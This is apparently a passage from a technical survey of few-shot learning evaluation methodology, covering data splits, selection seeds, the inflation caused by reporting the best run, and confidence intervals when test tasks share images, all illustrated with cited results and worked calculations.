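| Scheme | Test score, 64 labels | Correlation, 64 labels | Test score, 32 labels | Correlation, 32 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Splits | 79.0 | 0.72 | 73.6 | 0.57 |
| Cross-validation | 78.7 | 0.44 | 74.6 | 0.31 |
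| Minimum description length | 77.0 | 0.37 | 69.8 | 0.24 |

Zheng and colleagues recommend Multi-Splits on both measures and state that the number of labels doesn't affect this conclusion. Their correlation results support this. On test scores, however, Multi-Splits leads cross-validation by only 0.3 points with 64 labels and trails it by 1 point with 32, while standard deviations on single tasks are mostly between 1 and 5 points. It seems safer to conclude that larger validation sets make the choice of settings more trustworthy and that the two schemes reach about the same accuracy.

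Raising K has different effects in the three schemes. In Multi-Splits, the training and validation sets stay the same size, so more divisions only make the averages more precise. In cross-validation, each validation set shrinks as K grows. With 64 labeled examples and K = 16, each validation set has four examples, so one answer changes the score by 25 points. Zheng and colleagues varied K from 2 to 16 on three tasks and found Multi-Splits the least sensitive to K. They also tested the extreme case of cross-validation, in which each validation set is a single example. On RTE, the settings selected this way scored 63.9%, compared with 79.4% for Multi-Splits, and the correlation between validation and test scores was −0.51.

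They then used Multi-Splits with 32 labels to re-evaluate published methods, including ADAPET, a variant of PET, and P-tuning, which learns its prompt as a set of vectors. The comparison between these two changed on all three tasks for which they list the earlier scores:

| Task | ADAPET, earlier | P-tuning, earlier | ADAPET, re-evaluated | P-tuning, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 76.5 | 76.5 | 74.3 | 63.3 |
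| WiC (word meanings) | 54.4 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 55.5 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 89.0 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 85.3 |

A tie on RTE became a gap of 11 points, and the order reversed on the other two tasks. The earlier scores came from separate papers with their own procedures, so the splits explain only part of the change. Only the RTE gap is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On COPA, for example, the gap is 3.5 points and the standard deviations are 4.0 and 3.3. If the re-evaluation used four runs, as in the comparison of schemes, that gap has a standard error of about 2.6 points, even when the runs are treated as independent.

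Multi-Splits also divides the same 32 or 64 labelled examples every time and always uses the same test set, so its standard deviation doesn't include the effect of having labelled different examples. To measure that effect, the evaluator has to draw new labelled sets and run Multi-Splits on each one.

### Splitting by class

In most few-shot image benchmarks, the split assigns whole classes to training, validation or testing, so a meta-learning method is tested on classes it has never seen. The widely used miniImageNet has 64 training classes and only 20 test classes. An evaluator can build an enormous number of tasks from those 20 classes, but all of the tasks depend on which classes the split assigned to testing.

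Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, measured how often a single draw of test classes misleads a comparison. They used two trained models whose accuracy differed by 0.5 points over a pool of 120 unused classes. They drew 20 test classes from the pool 100 times and scored both models on 20,000 tasks each time. The worse model scored higher in 15% of the draws. In another 25%, the better model led by more than 1 point, over twice its true lead. With so many tasks per draw, hardly any of this error came from sampling tasks.

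They repeated the experiment on tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark, with a pool of 552 classes and the same true gap of 0.5 points:

| Training classes | Test classes | Worse model wins | Lead overstated by more than 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20 | 20% | 23% |
| 64 | 160 | 0% | 7% |
| 351 | 20 | 9% | 15% |
| 351 | 160 | 0% | 1% |

More test classes helped most. More training classes also helped, though the models differed between those two conditions. A larger true gap was easier to detect, but in the miniImageNet version with 552 classes, the worse model still scored higher 10% of the time when the gap was a full point, which is about the size of many published improvements.

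Splitting by class also means that training and test tasks come from different distributions, because each task is a combination of classes. Repeating the split does not remove this difference, even if the evaluator assigns classes at random. If both sets of tasks came from the same distribution over class combinations, thousands of training tasks would be very unlikely to include only the 64 training classes and none of the 20 test classes. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method transfers to new classes, which is not what every application needs. A recommendation system, for example, may have to serve new shoppers whose tastes combine familiar product features.

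The best method can differ between these two situations. Setlur and colleagues found that on miniImageNet's unseen classes, a method based on support vector machines scored 77.7% and prototypical networks, which compare each query with the average of each class, scored 76.2%. On a shoe-recommendation benchmark where training and test tasks came from the same distribution, prototypical networks scored 77.7% and the support vector method scored 74.1%. Averaging over many class splits would make the miniImageNet result more precise, but it would not show which method works better for the recommendation system.

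Validation also becomes less reliable, because the validation classes differ from the test classes. In one training run, accuracy on the validation classes generally kept rising while accuracy on the test classes fell after the thirtieth pass through the data. On another benchmark, FC-100, the saved model with the best validation score was 0.7 to 1.2 points worse than the best one available. Methods often differed by less than 1.5 points.

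### Choosing the number of splits and what to re-tune

Five splits are a reasonable minimum for estimating an average, but they give a poor estimate of how much results vary between splits. For confidence intervals, 15 to 25 splits are better. Nadeau and Bengio found little gain in statistical power beyond 15, and *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) recommends about 25 for its method, with intervals that hardly narrow after 50. For 80/20 splits, Nadeau and Bengio's correction puts the standard error 34% above the limit it approaches as splits are added when there are five splits, 13% above with 15, and 8% above with 25. Beyond 25 splits, new data or more test classes help more than further splits.

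A count of repeated data splits should include only runs that differ in their data. *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws 20 support sets per dataset and trains with three seeds on each. It averages the results from the three seeds for each support set, then computes the spread over the 20 averages, so the 60 training runs count as 20 repeats. All of them use the same test set, so the spread doesn't include variation from the choice of test examples.

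Ideally, the evaluator tunes each method separately on every split, using only that split's training and validation data. Eve and colleagues treat tuning as part of the method, so a method that is hard to tune with few examples deserves its lower score. For in-context learning, tuning includes choosing the prompt wording and the number of examples. If full tuning takes too much compute, the evaluator can re-tune only the settings that matter most. When Zheng and colleagues varied one setting at a time on RTE, the test scores had a standard deviation of 10.0 points across prompt wordings and 0.65 across learning rates. On another of their tasks, the learning rate mattered almost as much as the wording, so it is worth checking which settings matter on a given task before choosing what to re-tune.

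Tuning once and reusing the settings on every split takes less compute, but it can leak information, because examples used to choose the settings on the first split may appear in the test set of the second. Setting aside data for tuning and excluding it from every test set prevents this. Every method compared should also get the same tuning budget.

To check whether a result depends on one split, the evaluator can list every method's score on every split and recompute the ranking with each split left out in turn. If leaving out one split changes the winner, the data don't support a claim about which method is better. A split on which all the methods do unusually well or badly affects their absolute scores more than their order, but it may point to a fault such as duplicated examples or a missing class. It can also show that the data come in groups, like the hazelnut images from different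 acquisition units. Purely random splits may then give scores that are too optimistic for new groups. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of evaluation practice, advises choosing splits according to the purpose of the evaluation. If validation and test rankings agree only weakly, the comparison may also depend on which settings each method happened to get.

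## Repeating the selection strategy

A selection strategy can choose different examples each time it runs, even from the same labelled pool. Repeating it with new selection seeds shows how much the score depends on which examples it chooses.

### Why a strategy's choices vary

Some strategies have a random starting point. Margin, one of the 23 strategies that Pecher and colleagues compared, selects examples for which the model gives two classes almost equal probability. It picks the first example of each class at random and then adds one per class in each round. A different first example changes the model's class probabilities, and so can change every later pick.

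The same strategy can be random in one setting and not in another. For meta-learning and fine-tuning, the Similarity strategy starts from one random example per class and adds the examples closest to those already chosen. For in-context learning, it selects the labelled examples closest to each query, so there is no random start.

The training run that scores the examples is another source of variation. Most of the strategies train a model for a tenth of the usual number of passes through the data, then rank examples by how the model handles them. New starting parameters or a new data order can change the scores and therefore which examples near the cut-off are selected. GraNd, which ranks examples by their contribution to reducing the training loss, reduces this variation by averaging over several training runs. Training the scoring model once and reusing its scores for every seed saves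 computing time, but the reported spread then excludes this variation.

Ties can also matter. The Forgetting strategy counts how often the model gets an example wrong after getting it right on the previous pass. Short training runs produce small counts, so many examples are likely to tie, and the support set then depends on how the code breaks those ties. If the code takes whichever example comes first in the file, the strategy will look stable across seeds even though shuffling the file would change its choices.

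### How much individual strategies vary

In the ten selection runs by Pecher and colleagues, two strategies, Glister and Graph-Cut, returned the same examples every time, and their accuracy did not vary. Most other core-set strategies, which look for a small subset that represents the whole dataset, had standard deviations of 0 to 0.1 points. Strategies with random starting points varied more. ACSESS, the paper's own method, adds up the weighted scores of several strategies, and its standard deviation reached 0.5 points. The seed affected in-context learning and the meta-learning method MAML more than few-shot fine-tuning.

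These figures are for runs averaged over five splits. If the choices on different splits are independent, the standard deviation on a single split is about √5 times as large, or 1.1 points instead of 0.5.

The zeros also depend on the set-up. With 80 queries per task and 80% accuracy, random sampling of queries alone would give the average accuracy over 3,000 tasks a standard deviation of about 0.08 percentage points. The accuracy of a strategy that always returned the same examples would therefore vary slightly between runs if every run used new tasks. Pecher and colleagues attribute the zeros to the large number of repeats, but averaging shrinks a spread without removing it. More likely, the runs shared their tasks or the figures are rounded. To isolate seed sensitivity, an evaluator should keep the tasks the same across selection seeds.

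### Why zero variation is not certainty

A deterministic strategy always returns the same examples for the same inputs. Those inputs include the labelled pool, so a new pool can change the chosen examples and the score. In the three-term variance formula, this variation counts toward the split term rather than the selection term, so extra seeds can't reduce it.

In the earlier invented example, with variance components of 1 for the split and 4 for selection, five splits with ten random support sets each gave a standard error of 0.53 points. Suppose a deterministic strategy's support sets differ in quality from pool to pool as much as the random ones do. Its ten runs on each split all use the same set, so the variance of the average is (1 + 4)/5 plus a negligible amount for tasks, and the standard error is 1.0 points. Its average is therefore less certain than that of random selection, even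 though its choice of support set doesn't vary across seeds. A good strategy may well vary less between pools than random selection does, but measuring this requires running it on new pools.

*Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a probable example of this. Its method, FEEDER, first cuts the training data down to a smaller pool, and an ordinary selector then chooses the prompt examples from that pool. With a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on two classification datasets, SUBJ and SST-2, a similarity selector had a reported spread of 0.1 to 0.2 when it chose from the full training data and 0.8 to 4.2 when it chose from FEEDER's pool. The spread was probably larger because the pool differed between seeds.

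Changing the target of a deterministic rule can have a similar effect. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) use a filter with no random element to select documents for training language models from scratch. The filter keeps the documents whose words best match those of a chosen set of benchmarks. When they switched to a different set, the filter replaced 55% of the documents it had kept from one collection.

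An evaluator can measure the effect of the labelled pool by redrawing it several times and running the strategy on each draw, with the test set kept fixed. Pecher and colleagues did something similar when they tested smaller pools, drawing each size ten times, but they report only the averages. A fully deterministic strategy needs only one run per pool.

### The two random baselines

Classic selection draws a new support set for each task, while random selection draws one set and uses it for all tasks. Both draw from the same distribution, so their expected scores are equal.

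The spread is very different. Suppose a dataset has only five classes, and that four equally likely support sets would score 76%, 78%, 82% and 84%. Both baselines then have an expected score of 80%, and the standard deviation across sets is √10, or 3.16 points. Leaving out all other sources of chance, the results are:

| Baseline | Expected score | Standard deviation of one 600-task run | Standard error over 50 runs |
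|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh set for every task | 80 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| One set reused for all tasks | 80 | 3.16 | 0.45 |

A run with fresh sets averages over 600 draws, so it scores almost exactly 80. A run with a reused set scores 76, 78, 82 or 84, and one run in four beats the fresh-set baseline by 4 points by chance alone.

The difference is smaller on datasets with many classes. If each task draws its five classes from seven, as in the SNIPS dataset, any two tasks share at least three classes and therefore use many of the same support examples. With 50 classes, two tasks share half a class on average, so the effects of good and bad examples partly cancel out within a run.

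Results from Pecher and colleagues are mostly consistent with equal expected scores. Across five language models, the reused set's score ranged from 0.04 points below classic selection to 0.46 points above it, with standard deviations across datasets of about 0.8 to 1.1 points. The exception is few-shot fine-tuning on text, where the reused set scored 0.26 points lower, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 across six datasets. That difference looks too consistent for chance, so the two baselines may have differed in some other way in that experiment.

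The reused set is the right baseline for someone who can label examples only once, because that person cares about the spread of single runs as well as the average. They would benefit from a strategy that raised the worst outcomes without changing the average, but a comparison with classic selection would not show this benefit, since averaging over fresh sets hides the bad outcomes. Classic selection is a good baseline for average accuracy because it estimates the expected score of random selection with very little noise.

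In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) used language models to decide whether a software requirement corresponds to a given design document, with randomly chosen examples in the prompt. Some sets of examples improved performance considerably over a prompt with no examples, while others made it worse, so an evaluation based on a single draw could have found either effect.

### Too few seeds and the best seed

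As with data splits, too few selection runs can put the worse of two strategies ahead. Suppose strategy A is 1 point better than strategy B on average, and scores from single runs of each are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. Comparing one run of each would rank B first about 36% of the time, while comparing averages over ten runs of each would do so about 13% of the time. If only a strategy's best run is reported, however, adding runs tends to inflate its score, because each run is another chance of an unusually high result.

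| Runs per strategy | Chance that B has the higher average | Expected excess of the best run over the true average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 21% | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 13% | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 0.6% | 4.5 points |

A researcher who ran random selection ten times and reported the best result would therefore appear to have found a strategy that adds about 3 points. If a competing method were run only once, the comparison would favour random selection because it had more attempts.

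The exaggeration can be smaller in practice and still matter. *LODESTAR* (2026) is a method for choosing among a language model's candidate answers. Its three training runs differed only in the seed used to group and order the training questions, and their F1 scores were 0.534, 0.528 and 0.539. The average gain over the main baseline was 0.019. Reporting only the best run would have raised the reported gain to 0.024, about a quarter more. The paper lists all three runs and uses the median one for its statistical tests.

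Picking the best of several random sets is legitimate if the choice uses validation data. This search is a selection strategy, so the evaluator should repeat all of it with new seeds and score each chosen set on test data. The search also needs labels for the validation examples and for every set tried, which a user with a budget of 25 labels doesn't have.

*The SelectGen Challenge* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a competition in which participants would choose 50 to 2,000 unlabelled inputs for human annotation, so that a text-generation model trained on them would perform as well as possible. The rules address the risk that an entrant could try many random sets and submit a good one, which would defeat the purpose of finding an algorithm that reliably identifies useful examples.

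In the main evaluation, the organisers would run each submitted algorithm themselves and train the same model, BART, on the examples it selected. If the algorithm was not deterministic, they would run it five times, combine the results and report the variance. A separate evaluation would accept each team's best outputs as an upper bound on performance. Teams would have to disclose how they chose the examples, including whether they picked the best of many runs or used information about the test set.

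Five runs make it less likely that a single lucky set decides the result but, as in a five-run pilot, they give only a rough estimate of the spread. The rule requires no repeat runs of a deterministic algorithm, so the competition would not measure how well such an algorithm performs with a different pool.

### How many runs a stable ranking needs

The most direct evidence comes from active learning, in which a strategy repeatedly chooses unlabelled examples for a person to label. Active learning usually involves more labels than few-shot learning, but the two share some selection strategies. In *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024) ran their best strategy, margin sampling, 100 times on the Splice dataset. They then drew random groups of 3, 5 or 50 runs and treated each group's average as a possible published result.

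Margin sampling scored higher than random selection on average over all 100 runs, but lower in some groups of three or five. The averages for groups of 50 were all close to the overall average, partly because each group contained half of the 100 runs. If no run was repeated within a group, these averages varied about 30% less than averages of 50 entirely new runs would.

Werner and colleagues also repeated their main comparison several times using three randomly chosen runs per method, and the final ranking changed. They settled on 50 runs for every experiment. Of the earlier benchmarks whose run counts they list, all but one used five or fewer.

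Some rankings remain uncertain even after 50 runs. The top three methods had average ranks of 4.8, 4.9 and 5.1 across the datasets. One of them, Galaxy, averaged 2.4 on a dataset of handwritten digits and 9.5 on Splice. The order of these three therefore depends on which datasets the benchmark includes, and more selection seeds would not change that.

Fixing as much as possible, including the model's initialisation, would make the results vary less, even with fewer runs. Werner and colleagues chose not to rely on this because earlier research had found that a labelled set chosen with one initialisation may not work well with another. *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (2020) had trained 25 models per method, using five initialisations on each of five starting sets. The standard deviation in accuracy was 1 to 2.5%, enough for a method to look better by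 chance.

### Seed counts in recent studies

Recent studies use anything from three to several dozen runs, but a run can either use a new set of examples or repeat the same one. Alturayeif and colleagues tested random examples by drawing five sets and running each one five times, which separates the effect of the set from randomness in the model's answers. They report a "variance in performance" of 0.03 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is probably a range or a standard deviation, since a true variance of that size would mean a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.28. Their main few-shot comparisons used one set of examples throughout, so every model received the same prompt content, but the results apply only to that set.

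Jin and colleagues used eight seeds and five orders of the examples, for a total of 40 runs. With five randomly selected examples in the prompt, Gemma-2 had an accuracy of 68.0% on SUBJ, with a reported spread of 7.1. The spread was 1.2 with similarity selection. Jin and colleagues call these figures variances, and if that is correct, the standard deviations are 2.7 and 1.1 points. The contrast was weaker on mathematics problems with Llama-3, where the spread was 5.4 to 7.3 for random selection and 3.2 to 5.6 for similarity selection. Choosing examples by a fixed rule does not remove other sources of chance, such as the order of the examples.

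Kim and colleagues used only three selection seeds and three separate training seeds because each model had to be trained on 70 billion tokens. Their filter is deterministic and needed no selection seeds, but random selection and a competing method that adds random noise to its document scores did. On the benchmarks that guided the selection, selection seeds and training seeds caused about the same amount of variation, so varying only the training seeds would have missed a comparable source of error. The methods ranked in the same order with every selection seed.

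*PULSE* (2026), a method for retrieving prompt examples, also used three selection seeds. The paper acknowledges that three seeds give only a coarse estimate of the variance and that the competing methods were not run with the same seeds, so the spread is known only for *PULSE*.

Researchers can use more seeds when each run takes little compute. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) studies software that helps reviewers find relevant documents, starting from a few they have already judged. For each dataset, it runs every method from the same 30 starting sets.

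A seed count is also hard to interpret if each seed changes several things at once. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025), each of the five seeds determines both the five prompt examples and the 200 test questions. At 80% accuracy, sampling the 200 questions gives a standard deviation of 2.8 points by itself, so the spread across seeds cannot isolate the effect of the examples.

*Towards Comparable Active Learning* (2023) proposes three seeds: one for the selection strategy, one for the data split and the batches of training data, and one for the model's initialisation and other internal randomness. With a single global seed, all of these steps draw from the same random sequence. If one strategy uses an extra random number, every later draw shifts, so two strategies run with the same seed may start from different model parameters. Separate seeds prevent this and let the evaluator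 repeat the selection while keeping everything else the same.

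## Choosing the number of test tasks and reading their error bar

Test tasks are usually the easiest part of a few-shot evaluation to repeat, because a new task can reuse examples that already have labels. For *Meta-Dataset*, a benchmark built from ten image datasets, Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) recommended averaging each method's accuracy over 600 test tasks per dataset, and many papers still use that number. *Few and Fewer* (2024), for example, draws 600 tasks for each dataset and type of task, and tests every method on the same tasks.

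### The usual interval

Most papers report the average with a 95% confidence interval:

mean ± 1.96 × σ/√T

Here σ is the standard deviation of accuracy across tasks, and T is the number of tasks. The standard error is σ/√T, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. If σ is 10 points and T is 600, the standard error is 10/24.5 = 0.41 points and the interval is ±0.80 points.

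Rearranging the formula gives the number of tasks needed for a half-width h, T = (1.96σ/h)². With σ = 10 points, an interval of ±1 point requires about 380 tasks, ±0.5 points about 1,540, and ±0.1 points about 38,400.

The interval applies only to the average. With σ = 10, scores on single tasks commonly fall up to 20 points above or below the mean. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro et al., 2024) found that current benchmarks do not reliably measure how well methods perform on individual tasks.

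Like repeated runs, the interval leaves out anything the evaluator held fixed, which for *VANTAGE-Bench* includes the prompt and the decoding settings.

### When tasks share examples

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, which is a poor assumption when the test set is small. No example appears twice within a task, but the same example can appear in several tasks because the evaluator normally returns all the examples to the pool before drawing the next task (sampling with replacement).

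DTD, a dataset of texture photographs, has 840 test images in seven classes. A 5-way 5-shot task with 15 queries per class uses 5 × 20 = 100 images, so 600 tasks draw images 60,000 times and each image appears about 71 times. There are only 21 ways to choose five classes out of seven.

The 600 tasks therefore share errors, and the variance of their average has two parts. Let m(D) be the average accuracy over every task that an evaluator could build from dataset D. Then

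variance of the average = σ²/T + variance of m(D) from one dataset to another

where σ now refers to the spread of tasks within one dataset. More tasks shrink the first part, but the second stays the same however many tasks the evaluator draws, as with averages over runs that share a data split. The usual interval measures only the first part.

Lafargue and colleagues call this a closed confidence interval. It gives the likely range of results if someone repeated the evaluation with new tasks from the same data. An open confidence interval gives the likely range of results with new data from the same distribution, which is what most readers want to know.

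To estimate an open interval, they sample images without replacement, discarding each task's images and stopping when too few are left for another task. No two tasks then share an image, but a small dataset yields only a few tasks. To allow for the resulting uncertainty in σ, they replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which is 2.45 for seven tasks.

### How much the two intervals differ

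Lafargue and colleagues compared the two schemes on nine of the Meta-Dataset test sets, using 5-way 5-shot tasks with 15 queries per class. These are their results for a logistic regression classifier trained for each task on features from CLIP, a pretrained image model. The average uses column follows from the size of each test set.

| Dataset | Test images | Average uses of each image in 600 tasks | 600 tasks, with replacement | Without replacement |
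|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | 71 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| VGG Flower | 1,425 | 42 | 98.30 ± 0.23 | 99.39 ± 0.84 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 40 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
| CUB (birds) | 1,770 | 34 | 96.85 ± 0.28 | 97.24 ± 1.88 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 13,180 | 4.6 | 90.55 ± 0.49 | 91.04 ± 0.89 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | 4.5 | 70.86 ± 0.88 | 74.78 ± 1.89 |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | 1.5 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
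| MSCOCO (common objects) | 151,545 | 0.4 | 72.27 ± 0.78 | 67.97 ± 0.63 |
| Quickdraw (sketches) | 7,710,295 | 0.008 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

On DTD, the open interval is almost nine times as wide as the closed one. The open interval was probably computed from only seven tasks, because all four DTD averages in the paper equal a whole number of correct answers out of 525, the total for seven tasks of 75 queries. The choice of interval changes the conclusions. Fine-tuning CLIP scored 76.87 ± 0.56 with replacement, clearly below logistic regression, but the open intervals for the two methods overlap.

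On Quickdraw, the open interval is narrower because it uses more tasks. The ratio of the widths implies about 2,000 tasks, although the dataset has enough images for 77,000, so the run probably stopped early. With 600 tasks, hardly any image appears twice, so the closed interval of ±0.66 is also a reasonable open interval for new sketches of the same classes. Lafargue and colleagues accept that the usual method may be a fair approximation on datasets this large.

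One sentence in their paper states that closed intervals are on average 3.8 times larger than open ones, but the two terms appear to be swapped. Across the 36 pairs of intervals in their main comparison of two methods on two models, the open interval is on average 4.0 times as wide as the closed one. The ratio ranges from 0.55 on Quickdraw to 11.3 on DTD, so neither average is useful as a correction factor.

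The VGG Flower interval of 99.39 ± 0.84 extends past 100% because the formula puts equal margins on both sides of the mean, even when the scores are skewed. A bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the task scores many times, stays within the possible range.

Sampling with replacement makes the error bar too narrow, but it doesn't make the average worse. If the classes are equally large, an average over very many overlapping tasks is at least as precise as an average over a few separate ones, because it uses each image in many combinations. The better estimate for DTD is therefore 79.59. Its error as an estimate for new texture photographs is larger than ±0.52 and probably smaller than ±4.50, the error bar of the seven-task average.

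### Why the averages differ too

On Traffic Signs, the average fell by 6.0 points with sampling without replacement, from 82.99 to 77.02. It fell by 7 to 9 points for the other three combinations of model and method. The error bars are all about ±1 point, so chance is not a plausible explanation for these drops.

When images are sampled with replacement across tasks, every class is equally likely to appear in each task. Without replacement, the algorithm chooses at random among the classes that still have enough unused images, and stops when fewer than five such classes remain. Small classes run out first, so the later tasks contain only large ones.

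Suppose a dataset has five classes with 400 images each and five with 40, and each task takes 20 images from each of five classes. If images are drawn without replacement across tasks, each small class can appear in only two tasks. The small classes run out after about six tasks, and the remaining 15 or so tasks all use the five large classes. With replacement, only one task in 252 would use exactly those five. If the large classes are hard to tell apart, so that accuracy is 70% on tasks that use only those classes and 80% on the others, the average is about 80% with replacement and 73% without.

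The other datasets fit this explanation. Fungi and MSCOCO also have classes of very different sizes, and their averages moved by 3.9 and 4.3 points, well outside the intervals. Omniglot has 20 images in every class, and its average moved by 0.5 points. Quickdraw's average moved by 0.3 points, and its run apparently stopped long before the images ran out. DTD and Aircraft have classes of equal size and still moved by 4.4 and 5.9 points, but their open intervals are about that wide.

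Traffic Signs probably became harder because its largest classes look alike. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe the dataset in *Man vs. Computer*. They report unbalanced class frequencies and point out that speed-limit signs look very similar. The 30 and 50 km/h limits are the two largest classes, so they would be among the last to run out of images.

The two sets of results may also differ because they come from different versions of the code. Lafargue and colleagues modified the sampler in an existing code repository to draw only without replacement, and used the original version for the results with replacement.

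If the explanation is right, the two schemes estimate different quantities on unbalanced data. Sampling with replacement weights every class equally, while sampling until the images run out gives large classes more weight. This difference in weighting could also explain why one comparison on Traffic Signs reversed when Lafargue and colleagues switched to a paired comparison without replacement. It seems more likely than their suggestion that the dataset happens to favour one method, because both results come from the same images.

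An evaluator can avoid the problem by dividing each class's images into separate parts, for example five, and drawing several hundred tasks within each part with replacement. Every class is then equally likely to be drawn in each part. The parts share no images, so the standard deviation of their five averages, divided by √5, gives a standard error for new images of the same classes. The 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean. DTD would have 24 images per class in each part, just enough for tasks that need 20. Classes too small to divide this way need fewer parts or smaller tasks.

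### Shared classes and near-duplicate images

Sampling without replacement stops tasks from sharing images, but they can still share classes. Seven DTD tasks have 35 class slots, and the dataset has only seven classes, so each class appears in about five tasks. The open interval therefore covers new photographs of the same textures but not new kinds of texture. This omission can matter because the choice of test classes alone can put the worse of two models ahead.

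Omniglot is an exception because a task with 5 support examples and 15 queries per class uses all 20 drawings of each character, so no character can appear in a second task. The open interval for this dataset therefore also reflects variation between characters.

Images may also be related in ways that the sampler ignores. Stallkamp and colleagues took the Traffic Signs images from video shot in a moving car, and kept 30 frames of each physical sign. They put all the frames of a sign on the same side of the data split to keep the two sets independent. A few-shot sampler that treats every frame as a separate image can put frames of one sign into several tasks, or into both the support set and the queries of a single task.

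The 39,252 images show only about 1,300 different signs. With one frame per sign, the images would fill at most 13 tasks, and the interval for CLIP with logistic regression would be about ±6.6 points instead of ±0.92. The right width is probably between these two, because frames of the same sign differ in distance, lighting and blur. For data like this, the evaluator should assign whole groups of related images to tasks, or to the five parts described above.

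### How many queries per task

When tasks cannot share images, larger tasks mean fewer tasks. For C classes with N images each, and tasks with K classes, S support examples and Q queries per class, the number of tasks is about

T ≈ CN/(K(Q + S))

The variance of a single task's score also depends on Q. Call it u + v/Q, where u comes from differences between classes and support sets, and v/Q is the noise from scoring only a limited number of queries. Dividing by T gives

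variance of the average = (K/CN) × (Q + S) × (u + v/Q) = (K/CN) × (uQ + Sv/Q + Su + v)

The term uQ grows with Q because using more queries per task leaves fewer tasks, while Sv/Q shrinks because each task score is more precise. The variance is therefore U-shaped in Q, with its minimum at Q = √(Sv/u). The size of the dataset affects the variance but not the best Q. The best Q increases with S because each task uses S support images per class, however many queries it has.

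Lafargue and colleagues, who derived this result, consider its constants hard to estimate, but published results can give rough values. For CLIP with logistic regression on Aircraft, an interval of ±0.85 over 600 tasks implies that σ is 10.6 points, a variance of 113. At 75.8% accuracy, 75 queries contribute about 75.8 × 24.2/75 = 24.5 of that variance. Subtracting this from 113 leaves u ≈ 88, and v is 24.5 × 15 ≈ 367. The best number of queries is then √(5 × 367/88), or between 4 and 5 per class.

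| Queries per class | Tasks from 1,500 images | Standard deviation of one task | Standard error of the average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 21.3 | 3.0 | ±6.1 |
| 5 | 30 | 12.7 | 2.3 | ±4.7 |
| 15 | 15 | 10.6 | 2.7 | ±5.9 |
| 50 | 5 | 9.8 | 4.4 | ±12.1 |

The estimate for 15 queries is close to the ±5.59 that Lafargue and colleagues measured. Switching from 15 queries to 5 would narrow the interval by about a fifth without any new data.

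They first tested the U shape on artificial data, with two classes drawn from overlapping bell curves and a classifier that picks the class with the nearer average. With one support example per class, a single query gave the lowest variance. With 20 or more, the variance was lowest when one large task used all the data, as in an ordinary train-test evaluation. On real images, the best number of queries per class was about 1 for 1 shot, 5 for 5 shots and 7 for 10 shots, compared with the customary 15. They found similar values with a second image model, DINOv2.

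The practical gain was small in their benchmark. When both methods in a comparison ran on the same tasks, using the better query counts raised the number of comparisons with a clear result from 94 to 97.

These query counts apply only when the supply of images limits the number of tasks. If tasks can share images, T no longer depends on Q, so adding queries to each task always makes the average more precise, and the limit becomes computing time.

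### Balancing tasks and test examples in FLEX

*FLEX* (Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, 2021), a few-shot benchmark for language tasks, works out how to divide limited computing time between more tasks and more test examples per task. Of the six earlier evaluations it lists, two used a single test task per dataset, two used 5, one used 10 and one used 1,000.

They began by measuring costs with UniFew, a language model that they fine-tuned on each task's support set. FLEX also includes an equal number of zero-shot tasks, which have no support examples. For T tasks of each kind with an average of n test examples, the cost for one dataset is

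cost = T × (set-up time + n × time per test example)

with both times summed over the few-shot and zero-shot versions. Set-up took 95 to 98 seconds for a few-shot task, nearly all of it training, and 1 to 3 seconds for a zero-shot task. One test example took roughly a tenth of a second. (The paper gives a range of "0.7–0.11" seconds, but 0.7 would far exceed its own budget, so the lower figure is probably 0.07.) Training on one more task therefore cost about as much as scoring a thousand more test examples, which favours large test sets.

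Next, they simulated the benchmark with different budgets and ways of allocating them. In each simulated run, they drew each task's true accuracy from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points around the overall mean. They then generated right and wrong answers, computed a 95% bootstrap interval, and checked whether it contained the true mean. They repeated this 1,000 times for each design, with true means from 30% to 95%.

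At every budget, the intervals needed more than 60 tasks to contain the true mean close to 95% of the time. The bootstrap makes intervals too narrow when there are few task scores to resample. With five tasks, they would contain the true mean about 85% of the time, according to a calculation that assumes normally distributed scores. Using the t-distribution largely corrects this but makes the intervals very wide. If σ is 5 points, five tasks give an interval of ±6.2 points even with unlimited test examples.

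A budget of 36 GPU-hours for the whole benchmark was the smallest whose best design used more than 60 tasks. Increasing it to 48 hours narrowed the interval by 13%, and the next three increases narrowed it by 9%, 7% and 5%. Bragg and colleagues stopped at 48 hours because of these diminishing returns. The final design has 90 few-shot and 90 zero-shot tasks per dataset, averaging about 470 test examples each.

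When to stop is a matter of judgement. An interval whose width is inversely proportional to the square root of the budget narrows by 13% between 36 and 48 hours. Each further 12 hours is a smaller proportional increase in the budget, so it narrows the interval by less. Someone who needs to detect a small difference would still have good reason to continue.

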